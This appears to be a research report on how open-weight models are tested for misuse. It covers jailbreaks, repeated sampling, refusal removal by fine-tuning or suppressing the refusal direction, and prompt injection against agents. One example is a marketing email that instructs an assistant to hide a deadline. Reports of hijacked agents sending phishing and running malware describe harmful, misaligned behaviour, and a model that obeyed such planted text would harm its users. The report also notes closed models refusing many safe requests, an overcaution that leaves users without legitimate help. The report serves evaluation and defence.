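Some harmful work needs no jailbreak because nothing in the request looks malicious. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test built on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In each task, the model works as an agent that receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for its flaw, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

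The same model had refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests. CAISI concluded that its safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request is not framed as overtly malicious. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also did not stop it from attempting exploit development.

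Refusing all such work would be a poor solution because defenders also need to find and reproduce flaws. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both safe and risky help. They divided each of 430 tasks into explaining a flaw, demonstrating it, and turning it into a working attack. Security experts rated how close each demonstration would bring someone to an attack. *CyberDualEval* counted explanations and low-rated demonstrations as safe to help with, and the rest as risky.

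Each model received 1,290 requests. Among the three open-weight models, GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. Saebo and colleagues could check the results of some tasks by running the submitted code against vulnerable and patched software. On those tasks, the open-weight models succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

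Providers' filters, which operate outside the model weights and include automatic switches to another model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. The test therefore gives little reason to think that closed developers have trained better judgement into their models. It is good evidence of how much protection a company loses when it downloads a model and adds no filter.

Testers also need to check any work a model did before refusing. In 12 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left working code in its workspace when it refused. A model that refuses a complete task may still help someone who splits it into smaller tasks that look more innocent.

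### How repeated attempts add up

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later without any change. Let $p$ be the probability that one try succeeds. It fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next, all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

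$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a request that succeeds 1% of the time. With 90 tries, the probability of at least one success is $1-0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. Someone running the model at home can make all 90 tries without being observed.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, with no jailbreak and at a common default setting for randomness. The language-model judge found no successes when they sampled one response per request, but found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests when they sampled 100 responses for each.

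The formula also shows that a run of refusals proves little. Suppose a tester sends one request 100 times and the model refuses every time. If the true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the test can't confidently rule that rate out. At that rate, a user who tried another 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The chance of at least one judging error grows with the number of responses judged. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will wrongly mark at least one of 100 harmless responses. Evaluators should read the responses marked as harmful before reporting them as successful attacks.

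Attempts can reasonably be treated as independent when the tester starts a new conversation each time and keeps the request and settings the same. They are not independent when an attacker learns from each refusal or when earlier messages stay in the conversation. The formula also requires a single value of $p$, so it applies to one request, not to an average over many. Suppose one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. Using that average as $p$, the formula gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 tries, but trying each request 90 times would succeed for only 1% of them.

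Real tests fall between these extremes. In Jiang and colleagues' repeated sampling of DeepSeek-R1, 6.3% of responses were unsafe. If every request had carried that same risk, about 28% would have produced at least one unsafe response in five tries, but 22% did. With only 60 requests, the difference could be due to chance, but the figure would also be lower if some requests were riskier than others.

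Early attempts can look especially productive because the easiest requests succeed first. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the first step of one iterative attack produced 247 of the attack's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third step.

When results are averaged over many requests, the remaining failures can also decline much more slowly than the exponential rate the formula gives for a single request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which they declined as a power of the number of tries, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the relationship is a clean power law. A tester can avoid relying on either curve by making, say, 100 attempts at each request and reporting how many requests had succeeded after one, ten and 100.

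### Whether visible reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering could make a model harder to misuse, because the model can first work out what a disguised request is for. Early results from OpenAI supported this. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let the closed models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and found that many kinds of attack succeeded less often. The success rate often approached zero, with important exceptions.

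Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models, varying trace length from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped the models resist prompt injection but made little difference to how often they refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of harmful requests at every length.

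The result changed when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning traces instead of the final answers. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of harmful requests with a safe trace fell by 20% to 40%. They explain this with the same formula as for repeated attempts, treating each token as another chance for something harmful to appear. Users of an open-weight model can read the whole trace.

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) summarizes conflicting research on whether reasoning makes models safer. It cites an attack on visible reasoning that cut refusals from 98% to below 2%, but also a comparison in which attacks succeeded less often against DeepSeek-R1 than against its non-reasoning counterpart (34.94% versus 39.14%). It suggests that the type of attack may explain the conflict, because studies that find reasoning makes models less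 safe often use attacks designed for reasoning models. The type of attack can't be the whole explanation, since the previous section described models that became less safe on direct requests when reasoning was on. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) also found that jailbreaks worked more often on models in thinking mode.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied when reasoning models form the decision to refuse. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open-weight models at the first token of the reasoning trace. It predicted whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (chance is 50%). Once a model had written the first fifth of its trace, different continuations rarely changed whether it refused.

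Ri and colleagues also compared the models with thinking on and off. The models made the same decision either way on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where thinking changed the decision, three of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Thinking did not make the models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

If a model makes its safety decision that early, training that decision directly may work better. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that teaching models to assess safety before they start reasoning significantly reduced attack success without harming reasoning ability. A long trace full of safety considerations is therefore weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

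### Compliance and real-world uplift

All these tests mostly measure whether a model complies. A sceptic can fairly object that compliance is not the same as danger. The answer may be wrong, the same information may be a web search away, or the person may lack the skill or materials to use it. What matters for harm is uplift, the difference the model makes to what someone can achieve:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model and other sources}) - P(\text{success with other sources alone})$$

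A jailbreak test does not estimate either probability, because how often a model complies with requests does not determine how much uplift it provides. A model that complies with only one request in a hundred could still provide a great deal of uplift.

A tester can first check that the help works. Saebo and colleagues did this for hacking by running the code. They also tested whether partial help was useful by giving two models a working demonstration of a flaw and asking for a full attack. With the most dangerous class of demonstrations, DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 of 27 to 26 of 27, so the demonstrations removed much of the remaining work, though the recipient was a capable model and not a human beginner.

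A tester also needs a baseline. Tech Against Terrorism ran web searches equivalent to its requests, collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded how much the models' responses added. Hadley reports that around a third of responses gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one output that went beyond the public information. These results answer part of the objection that a search engine offers the same help, but they are still judgements about text, because nobody in the study tried to use the answers. For a new open-weight model, the baseline should also include the models that people can already download, since they may offer the same help.

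Realistic exercises come closer to measuring practical ability. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average and finished the task in one of ten attempts. They concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. They also noted that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the target.

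A controlled trial would provide the most direct evidence. Researchers would give people of similar skill the same safe stand-in for a dangerous task. Half would use the jailbroken model and the web, and the rest would use only the web. The researchers would then compare how many people in each group succeeded and how long they took. Such trials are slow and expensive, and for some weapons even a stand-in task may be too dangerous.

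Real incidents are another source of evidence. Hadley writes that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

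## Testing what someone with the weights can do

A prompt test measures the model as its developer released it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can change the model, so testers have to change it too to find out what that person could do. A company may fine-tune the model for its own work and accidentally weaken the refusals. Other people remove the refusals on purpose, and a few may also train the model to be better at something dangerous. These changes differ greatly in cost, and testers can learn little about one by testing another.

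### Why refusals come off while ability stays

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Researchers can search these numbers for a direction, a particular combination that is high when the model is about to refuse and low when it is about to comply. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in ordinary chat models. Suppressing it reliably disabled refusals and did little damage to other abilities, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) recounts. Other work from that period found that safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer. Both findings suggest that refusal was a thin addition to the model, largely separate from its knowledge.

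A reasoning model writes a trace before its answer, which gives it more opportunities to decide whether to comply. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open reasoning models, generating up to five traces per prompt and five answers from each trace. Answers that followed the same trace agreed with one another much more than answers that followed different traces, so the trace influences the decision. In a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the trace often determined whether the model complied. For one request, the model complied almost fully in 15 continuations of one opening sentence and refused in all 15 continuations of another that meant nearly the same thing. This resembles the older finding about the first words of an answer, but here the effect occurs at the start of the trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained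 to reason about its safety policies, the decision formed more gradually.

These results can be reconciled with those of Ri and colleagues, who could often predict a refusal before the model had written any of its trace. Those predictions were far from perfect, and Yamaguchi's team chose prompts for the sentence-by-sentence analysis because the trace made a difference on those prompts.

Suppressing the refusal direction still increased harmful compliance in all four models, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered the model's score on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in the same distilled Llama model: refusal depends partly on the trace and partly on the activations. Interfering with the activations reversed only 39% of refusals when the original trace stayed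 in place, but 70% when there was no trace. Having the model write a new trace during the interference reversed 94% of refusals, and the new trace preserved about half of that effect after the interference stopped.

The trace doesn't always help. According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), several reasoning models with incomplete safety training suppress refusal at the end of the trace, just before the answer, even when they should refuse.

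So the 2024 picture is too simple for reasoning models, and the crudest way of removing refusals now does more damage. This is only slightly reassuring, because further training can change all the weights at once without anyone having to find where the refusals are.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to summarize its discharge letters. The training rewards good summaries, and nothing in it rewards the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, write down what the hospital would actually want:

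$$\text{minimize } E_{\text{task}}(W+\Delta) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad E_{\text{safe}}(W+\Delta)-E_{\text{safe}}(W) \le \epsilon$$

$W$ is the original weights, $\Delta$ is the change to them, and $E_{\text{task}}$ and $E_{\text{safe}}$ are the model's errors on the hospital's examples and on a set of safety examples. The goal is to minimize the error on the hospital's task while letting the error on safety examples grow by no more than a small amount, $\epsilon$. Ordinary fine-tuning omits this limit. Because many weights contribute to refusal, training on the task is likely to overwrite some of them.

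Kim and colleagues tested how freezing safety-relevant weights during fine-tuning affects a safety-trained version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They averaged a harm score (lower is safer) over direct requests and three jailbreak methods. The score was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0 when they froze the 10% of weights most relevant to safety, and 18.4 when they froze 50%. Their own method, which first rearranges the weights so that safety depends on fewer of them, scored 14.7 with 10% frozen. Llama 2 is an old model without a reasoning trace, so these results can't be used to predict what will happen to a current model, but they do show that the way a company fine-tunes a model can greatly affect its safety.

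Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field and ran their own tests in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken safety training. How well fine-tuning attacks worked depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. The researchers also point out that fine-tuning can instead make a model refuse harmless requests more often.

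Fine-tuning doesn't always erode a model's safety training. In Microsoft's test, Perplexity's R1-1776 was not clearly more harmful than DeepSeek-R1, the model it was fine-tuned from. Because the effect varies, a company can't rely on the original developer's safety results or on another company's experience. It needs to run the same harmful and harmless requests before and after its own fine-tuning, with the settings it will use in practice.

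### Removing refusals on purpose

Deliberately removing a model's safety training is cheap. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, puts the cost at about $1,200. The modified model complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer.

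GLM-5.3's refusals were not strong to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Modifying the model to remove its refusals doesn't always remove them completely. Stokel-Walker found a modified GLM-5.3 that, according to its creator, still refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

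The capabilities an attacker gets for $1,200 depend on what the developer has already taught the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. An attacker who removes the model's refusals benefits from that training without paying for it.

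### Adding harmful skill: the gpt-oss study

OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become in the hands of a much richer attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected to the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, because those figures describe the released version and a determined attacker would use a modified one.

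Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of about seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training system on a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

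The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. Before this training, the released model refused every question in one biology test about the stages of creating a biological threat, and so scored zero. It never refused anything in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. The training used public and internal datasets and included practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They compared the model with a no-refusal version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

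| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web search |

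The modified model scored higher than human experts on the long answers about threats, but lower on finding errors in protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search, so an attacker with far less money could probably have achieved much of it.

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges and kept professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score rose slightly after training, but the gain could have been due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

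The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, struggled with tools and abandoned promising approaches. A lack of hacking knowledge contributed little. In 74% of cases, the model didn't try to use the web. Other kinds of training and ways of choosing among several answers added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could achieve by trying again and again. They fitted this curve to their results:

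$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the formula for independent attempts. A smaller $\alpha$ means that repeated attempts tend to fail together, so each extra one adds less. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program, but that many attempts on a live system could attract attention.

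OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, OpenAI's internal threshold for serious risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision.

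### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

A developer's best attempt shows the maximum risk only if no attacker can do better. In August 2025 this was fairly reasonable to assume, since few attackers could match OpenAI's staff, software and data. But the weights will be available for years, and attackers will have better methods later. The result is therefore an estimate of what a very capable attacker could have done at the time, and "worst case" is too strong a name for it.

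Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, although earlier research had shown that using software to split work among several agents can improve results. They also didn't try putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from pretraining. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so the scores don't measure how much a real attacker would gain.

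OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models that had received neither the harmful training nor the same tools. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little. But the study's scores for the other models, such as DeepSeek R1-0528, don't measure how capable they would be with the same training and tools.

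The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because two models with equal scores can carry different risks. OpenAI can ban people who misuse o3 but not people who run a private copy of gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing each release with what is already available. A series of releases could each add only a little risk but together take open models past a dangerous threshold. Developers therefore need to judge the modified model's total capability as well as how much it adds.

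Both judgements will change over time. The extra risk from having released gpt-oss shrinks as stronger open-weight models appear, because attackers have better options. The model's own capability, however, can only grow as people find better tools and training methods for it.

The field has advanced considerably since OpenAI's cybersecurity results of August 2025. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's scenarios differed from OpenAI's, so comparing the two results doesn't show how fast models are improving, but it is no longer safe to assume that no open model can carry out such attacks.

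Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of its hacking ability, did so in 56 of 410. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, plus or minus about 4.6 points at 95% confidence if the attempts are independent. In another test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did so in none. A developer who had compared a new model with GLM-5.2 would have needed to redo the comparison within months.

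Delaying a release doesn't replace this kind of test. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios. A month after that period ended, Fasano and colleagues still found the safeguards easy to bypass.

### How common modified models are

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, Stokel-Walker reported in November. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking, but other models with similar descriptions stayed up.

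The count shows that modified models are easy to find, so an attacker may not need the $1,200 or the skill to modify one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but mass distribution makes modified models available to everyone else.

Estimating harm from the count is much harder. Uploaders choose the tags, and a tag doesn't prove that the removal worked or that the model can do anything dangerous. Several entries may be compressed copies of the same model. The word "uncensored" also covers very different things. Wallace and colleagues list R1-1776 as an example of an uncensored model, although Perplexity made it to answer political questions. Some people also want a model without refusals for legitimate security work.

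The count can't include versions that people make and keep on their own machines, or those that companies offer elsewhere. In September 2026, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* that a start-up had launched a version of GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals, for offensive security and testing. The company says its models still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

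As of 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Nathan Lambert's analysis, as summarized in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran privately. The lack of known attacks therefore doesn't give a usable estimate of harm, and neither do the thousands of uploads.

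### A procedure for a worst-case test

Casper and colleagues list testing modified models as an open technical problem, so testers have no settled standard to follow. The gpt-oss study is a good starting point, though some changes would help fill its gaps.

1. Choose the harm and the threshold before any training begins. Write down which result would count as serious help to an attacker, and ask someone outside the project to review the choice. Set one threshold for the modified model's total capability and another for how much it adds to existing open models.

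2. Define at least two attackers. One might have about a thousand dollars and want only to remove refusals. The other might have a seven-figure budget, skilled staff and time to train the model in a specialist subject. State what each attacker cannot do, such as build a new model from scratch.

3. Collect the data that each attacker could realistically obtain, including data that a hired expert could produce, and record what is missing. Keep the final test questions out of the training data. If the model can search the web, block pages that contain the answers, as Wallace and colleagues did. Store the modified weights securely and don't publish them.

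4. Give the model the best tools that attackers can get at the time of the test. Then score it as released, with refusals removed, with tools added, and after harmful training. Testing these versions separately shows which change creates the risk and how much an attacker would have to spend. Run ordinary ability tests as well, because a clumsy removal can damage the model and make it look safer than it is.

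5. Compare it with the strongest open-weight models available, with their refusals removed and the same tools. If the budget allows, put at least one of them through the same training. Include human experts and people using only a web search where this is safe, and report confidence intervals for all the differences.

6. Fix the stopping rule in advance. Stop if the model clearly crosses the threshold for total capability, since more training can't make that result reassuring. Otherwise, continue until the budget runs out or until at least two different training methods have stopped producing measurable gains. If only one method has levelled off, the method may be the problem. Report how the scores changed during training, so that readers can see whether they were still rising at the end.

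The test is worth repeating when much better tools or training methods appear. But weights can't be recalled once they are public, so the first test needs a margin between the measured result and the threshold to allow for improvements that attackers will make after release.

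## Testing for prompt injection when the model acts as an agent

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the model can do after reading the planted instructions, so testers run the model as an agent. Software gives the model a task and a set of tools, runs the tool commands it writes, and returns the results to it until the task is finished.

### An attack on an email assistant

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an assistant to check the inbox for urgent messages. One email concerns an important deadline, and another looks like marketing, but its author has added an instruction to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the model follows the instruction and gives the user a summary that looks normal.

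| Text | Who wrote it | How it looks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Request to check for urgent emails | User | Harmless |
| Email about the deadline | Genuine sender | Harmless |
| Marketing email with a planted instruction | Attacker | Like a request to tidy an inbox |
| Command to mark the deadline email as read | Model | Routine, if the user had asked for it |
| Summary that omits the deadline | Model | Like any other summary |

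None of this text has the harmful subject matter that refusal training teaches a model to recognize. The model also has no reliable way to tell who gave an instruction. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) traces the problem to an old weakness in computer security, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Agent software generally combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and emails into a single input. A mail program can display an email without acting on it, but a language model has to interpret the email to summarize it, and it interprets the user's request in the same way.

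Models rarely refuse planted instructions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, and none refused in more than 1.0% of runs. GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who only checked that the work was done would usually not have noticed the attack.

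### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources more authority than others, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Special markers in the input identify the author of each message, and the model should resolve conflicts in this order, from highest authority to lowest: system, developer, user, the model's own earlier messages, and text returned by tools. An email that the model opens with a tool has the lowest rank, so if an instruction inside it conflicts with the user's request, the model should follow the user's request. OpenAI trained the models on examples of conflicting messages to follow the higher-ranked one.

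In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message tried to make it say it anyway. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, passed 78.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. Yet both gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. OpenAI writes that more research is needed to understand why they did worse at prioritizing instructions.

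In this test, which OpenAI calls "prompt injection hijacking", the attacker is the user. In the email case, text from a tool conflicts with the user's instructions. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested both kinds of conflict in *IH-Benchmark* and found that a model that does well when the user is the attacker may not do comparably well when the conflicting text comes from a tool. The gpt-oss scores are therefore weak evidence about how an email assistant built on those models would behave.

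Better training helps. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions, with new attacks generated during training, and raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. They published the training set, so developers of open-weight models can use it. In INFUSE, planted instructions succeeded in 29.6% of runs against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and in 7.8% against SecAlign, Meta's version trained to resist them. Participants in a public competition, described below, still found attacks that worked against SecAlign. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, similarly describes ranking instructions as reducing the risk without eliminating it.

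An instruction's rank also depends on the deployer, the company or person who runs the model. If the deployer's software pastes incoming emails into the user's message, it gives instructions from anyone who emails the deployer the same rank as the user's.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In the September 2025 evaluation that found R1-0528 easy to jailbreak, CAISI also reported that agents running on the model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole users' login details. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, so the result is relevant to anyone hosting them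 privately.

A company can't work out from the ratio alone how often an attack would succeed, because a twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The ratio also averages over actions with very different consequences.

CAISI's July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 reported attack success rates on HijackEval, a private test in which an agent works with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI used one set of cases to choose the best of 31 publicly available attacks for each combination of model, attacker task and route into the agent. It then tried the chosen attacks on new cases covering four attacker tasks and three routes. A run counted as a hijacking even if the agent only partly completed the attacker's task. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

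In the second part of the test, CAISI used an automated system that wrote attacks for each model, tried them and searched for stronger ones. These adaptive attacks were more effective than those in the first part. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This part covered only one attacker task and one attack route, with five independent searches.

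The 2025 and 2026 results can't be combined to measure how much safer GLM-5.2 is than R1-0528, because the 2025 results compare DeepSeek with US models of that time, while the 2026 results compare GLM-5.2 with newer models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. As in CAISI's jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2, only the US models had external filters, so the comparison with US models doesn't isolate the effect of training.

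As with jailbreaks, the zero success rate for public attacks deserves less weight than the adaptive result. In early 2025, CAISI found a large gap between the two when it tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks well. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, it wrote new attacks using some of the test's office tasks and tried them on the others. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments they weren't designed for.

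GLM-5.2 is vulnerable to tailored attacks. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary planted instructions never worked on GLM-5.2 or MiniMax-M2.5, but attacks fitted to each model succeeded in up to 16% of runs on GLM-5.2 and up to 50% on MiniMax-M2.5. Open weights make such attacks easier to prepare, since an attacker can practise on a private copy without the target noticing.

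### A competition and a benchmark

Dziemian and colleagues' results, published in March 2026, come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final response to the user.

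Every model failed at least once. Participants' attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, in every scenario it faced.

The researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 0% of the time, although they often worked on other weak models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same one-way pattern. An attack developed against a stronger model may therefore well work on a company's weaker one.

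The attack success rates published by Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all tries, including failed attempts by beginners and the free tries participants could make before submitting an attack for judging. Across all models, this gives 3.2%, whereas dividing by only the 67,634 submitted attacks gives 12.8%. Because the rates include beginners' failures, the paper's description of them as an upper bound on what a single attack can achieve is too strong. The paper bases that description on the fact that participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less.

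INFUSE, from October 2026, tested agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Nguyen and colleagues combined 40 tasks, such as fixing software and organizing files, with 56 attacks hidden in, for example, file names, file contents and program output. Across 26,220 runs without added defences, the attacks' average success rate across the 19 models was 19.6%.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged these runs. Automated checks for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or changed password, gave a lower average of 15.4%, partly because the judge also counted agents that began to follow the attacker without finishing. However, the judge also missed 24 of 60 successful attacks in a human-checked sample that deliberately included many difficult cases.

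The lowest rate in INFUSE was 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a spending limit had cut those runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness. Most of the open-weight models were small or old, so the average is also a poor estimate for a current open-weight reasoning model.

### Why the rates can't be compared

| | CAISI's public attacks on GLM-5.2 | Competition | INFUSE |
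|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Best of 31 for each case | Written by 464 people | 56 prepared scenarios |
| What the rate counts | Cases tested with the chosen attack | Every try, including drafts | Runs of one task with one attack |
| Success | Harmful task at least partly done | Harmful action, usually concealed | Attack changes the agent's actions or decisions |
| Agent's work | Email, calendar, documents | Office tools, coding, using a screen | Terminal commands |
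| Result | 0% | 0.5% to 8.5% | 3.2% to 41.9% |

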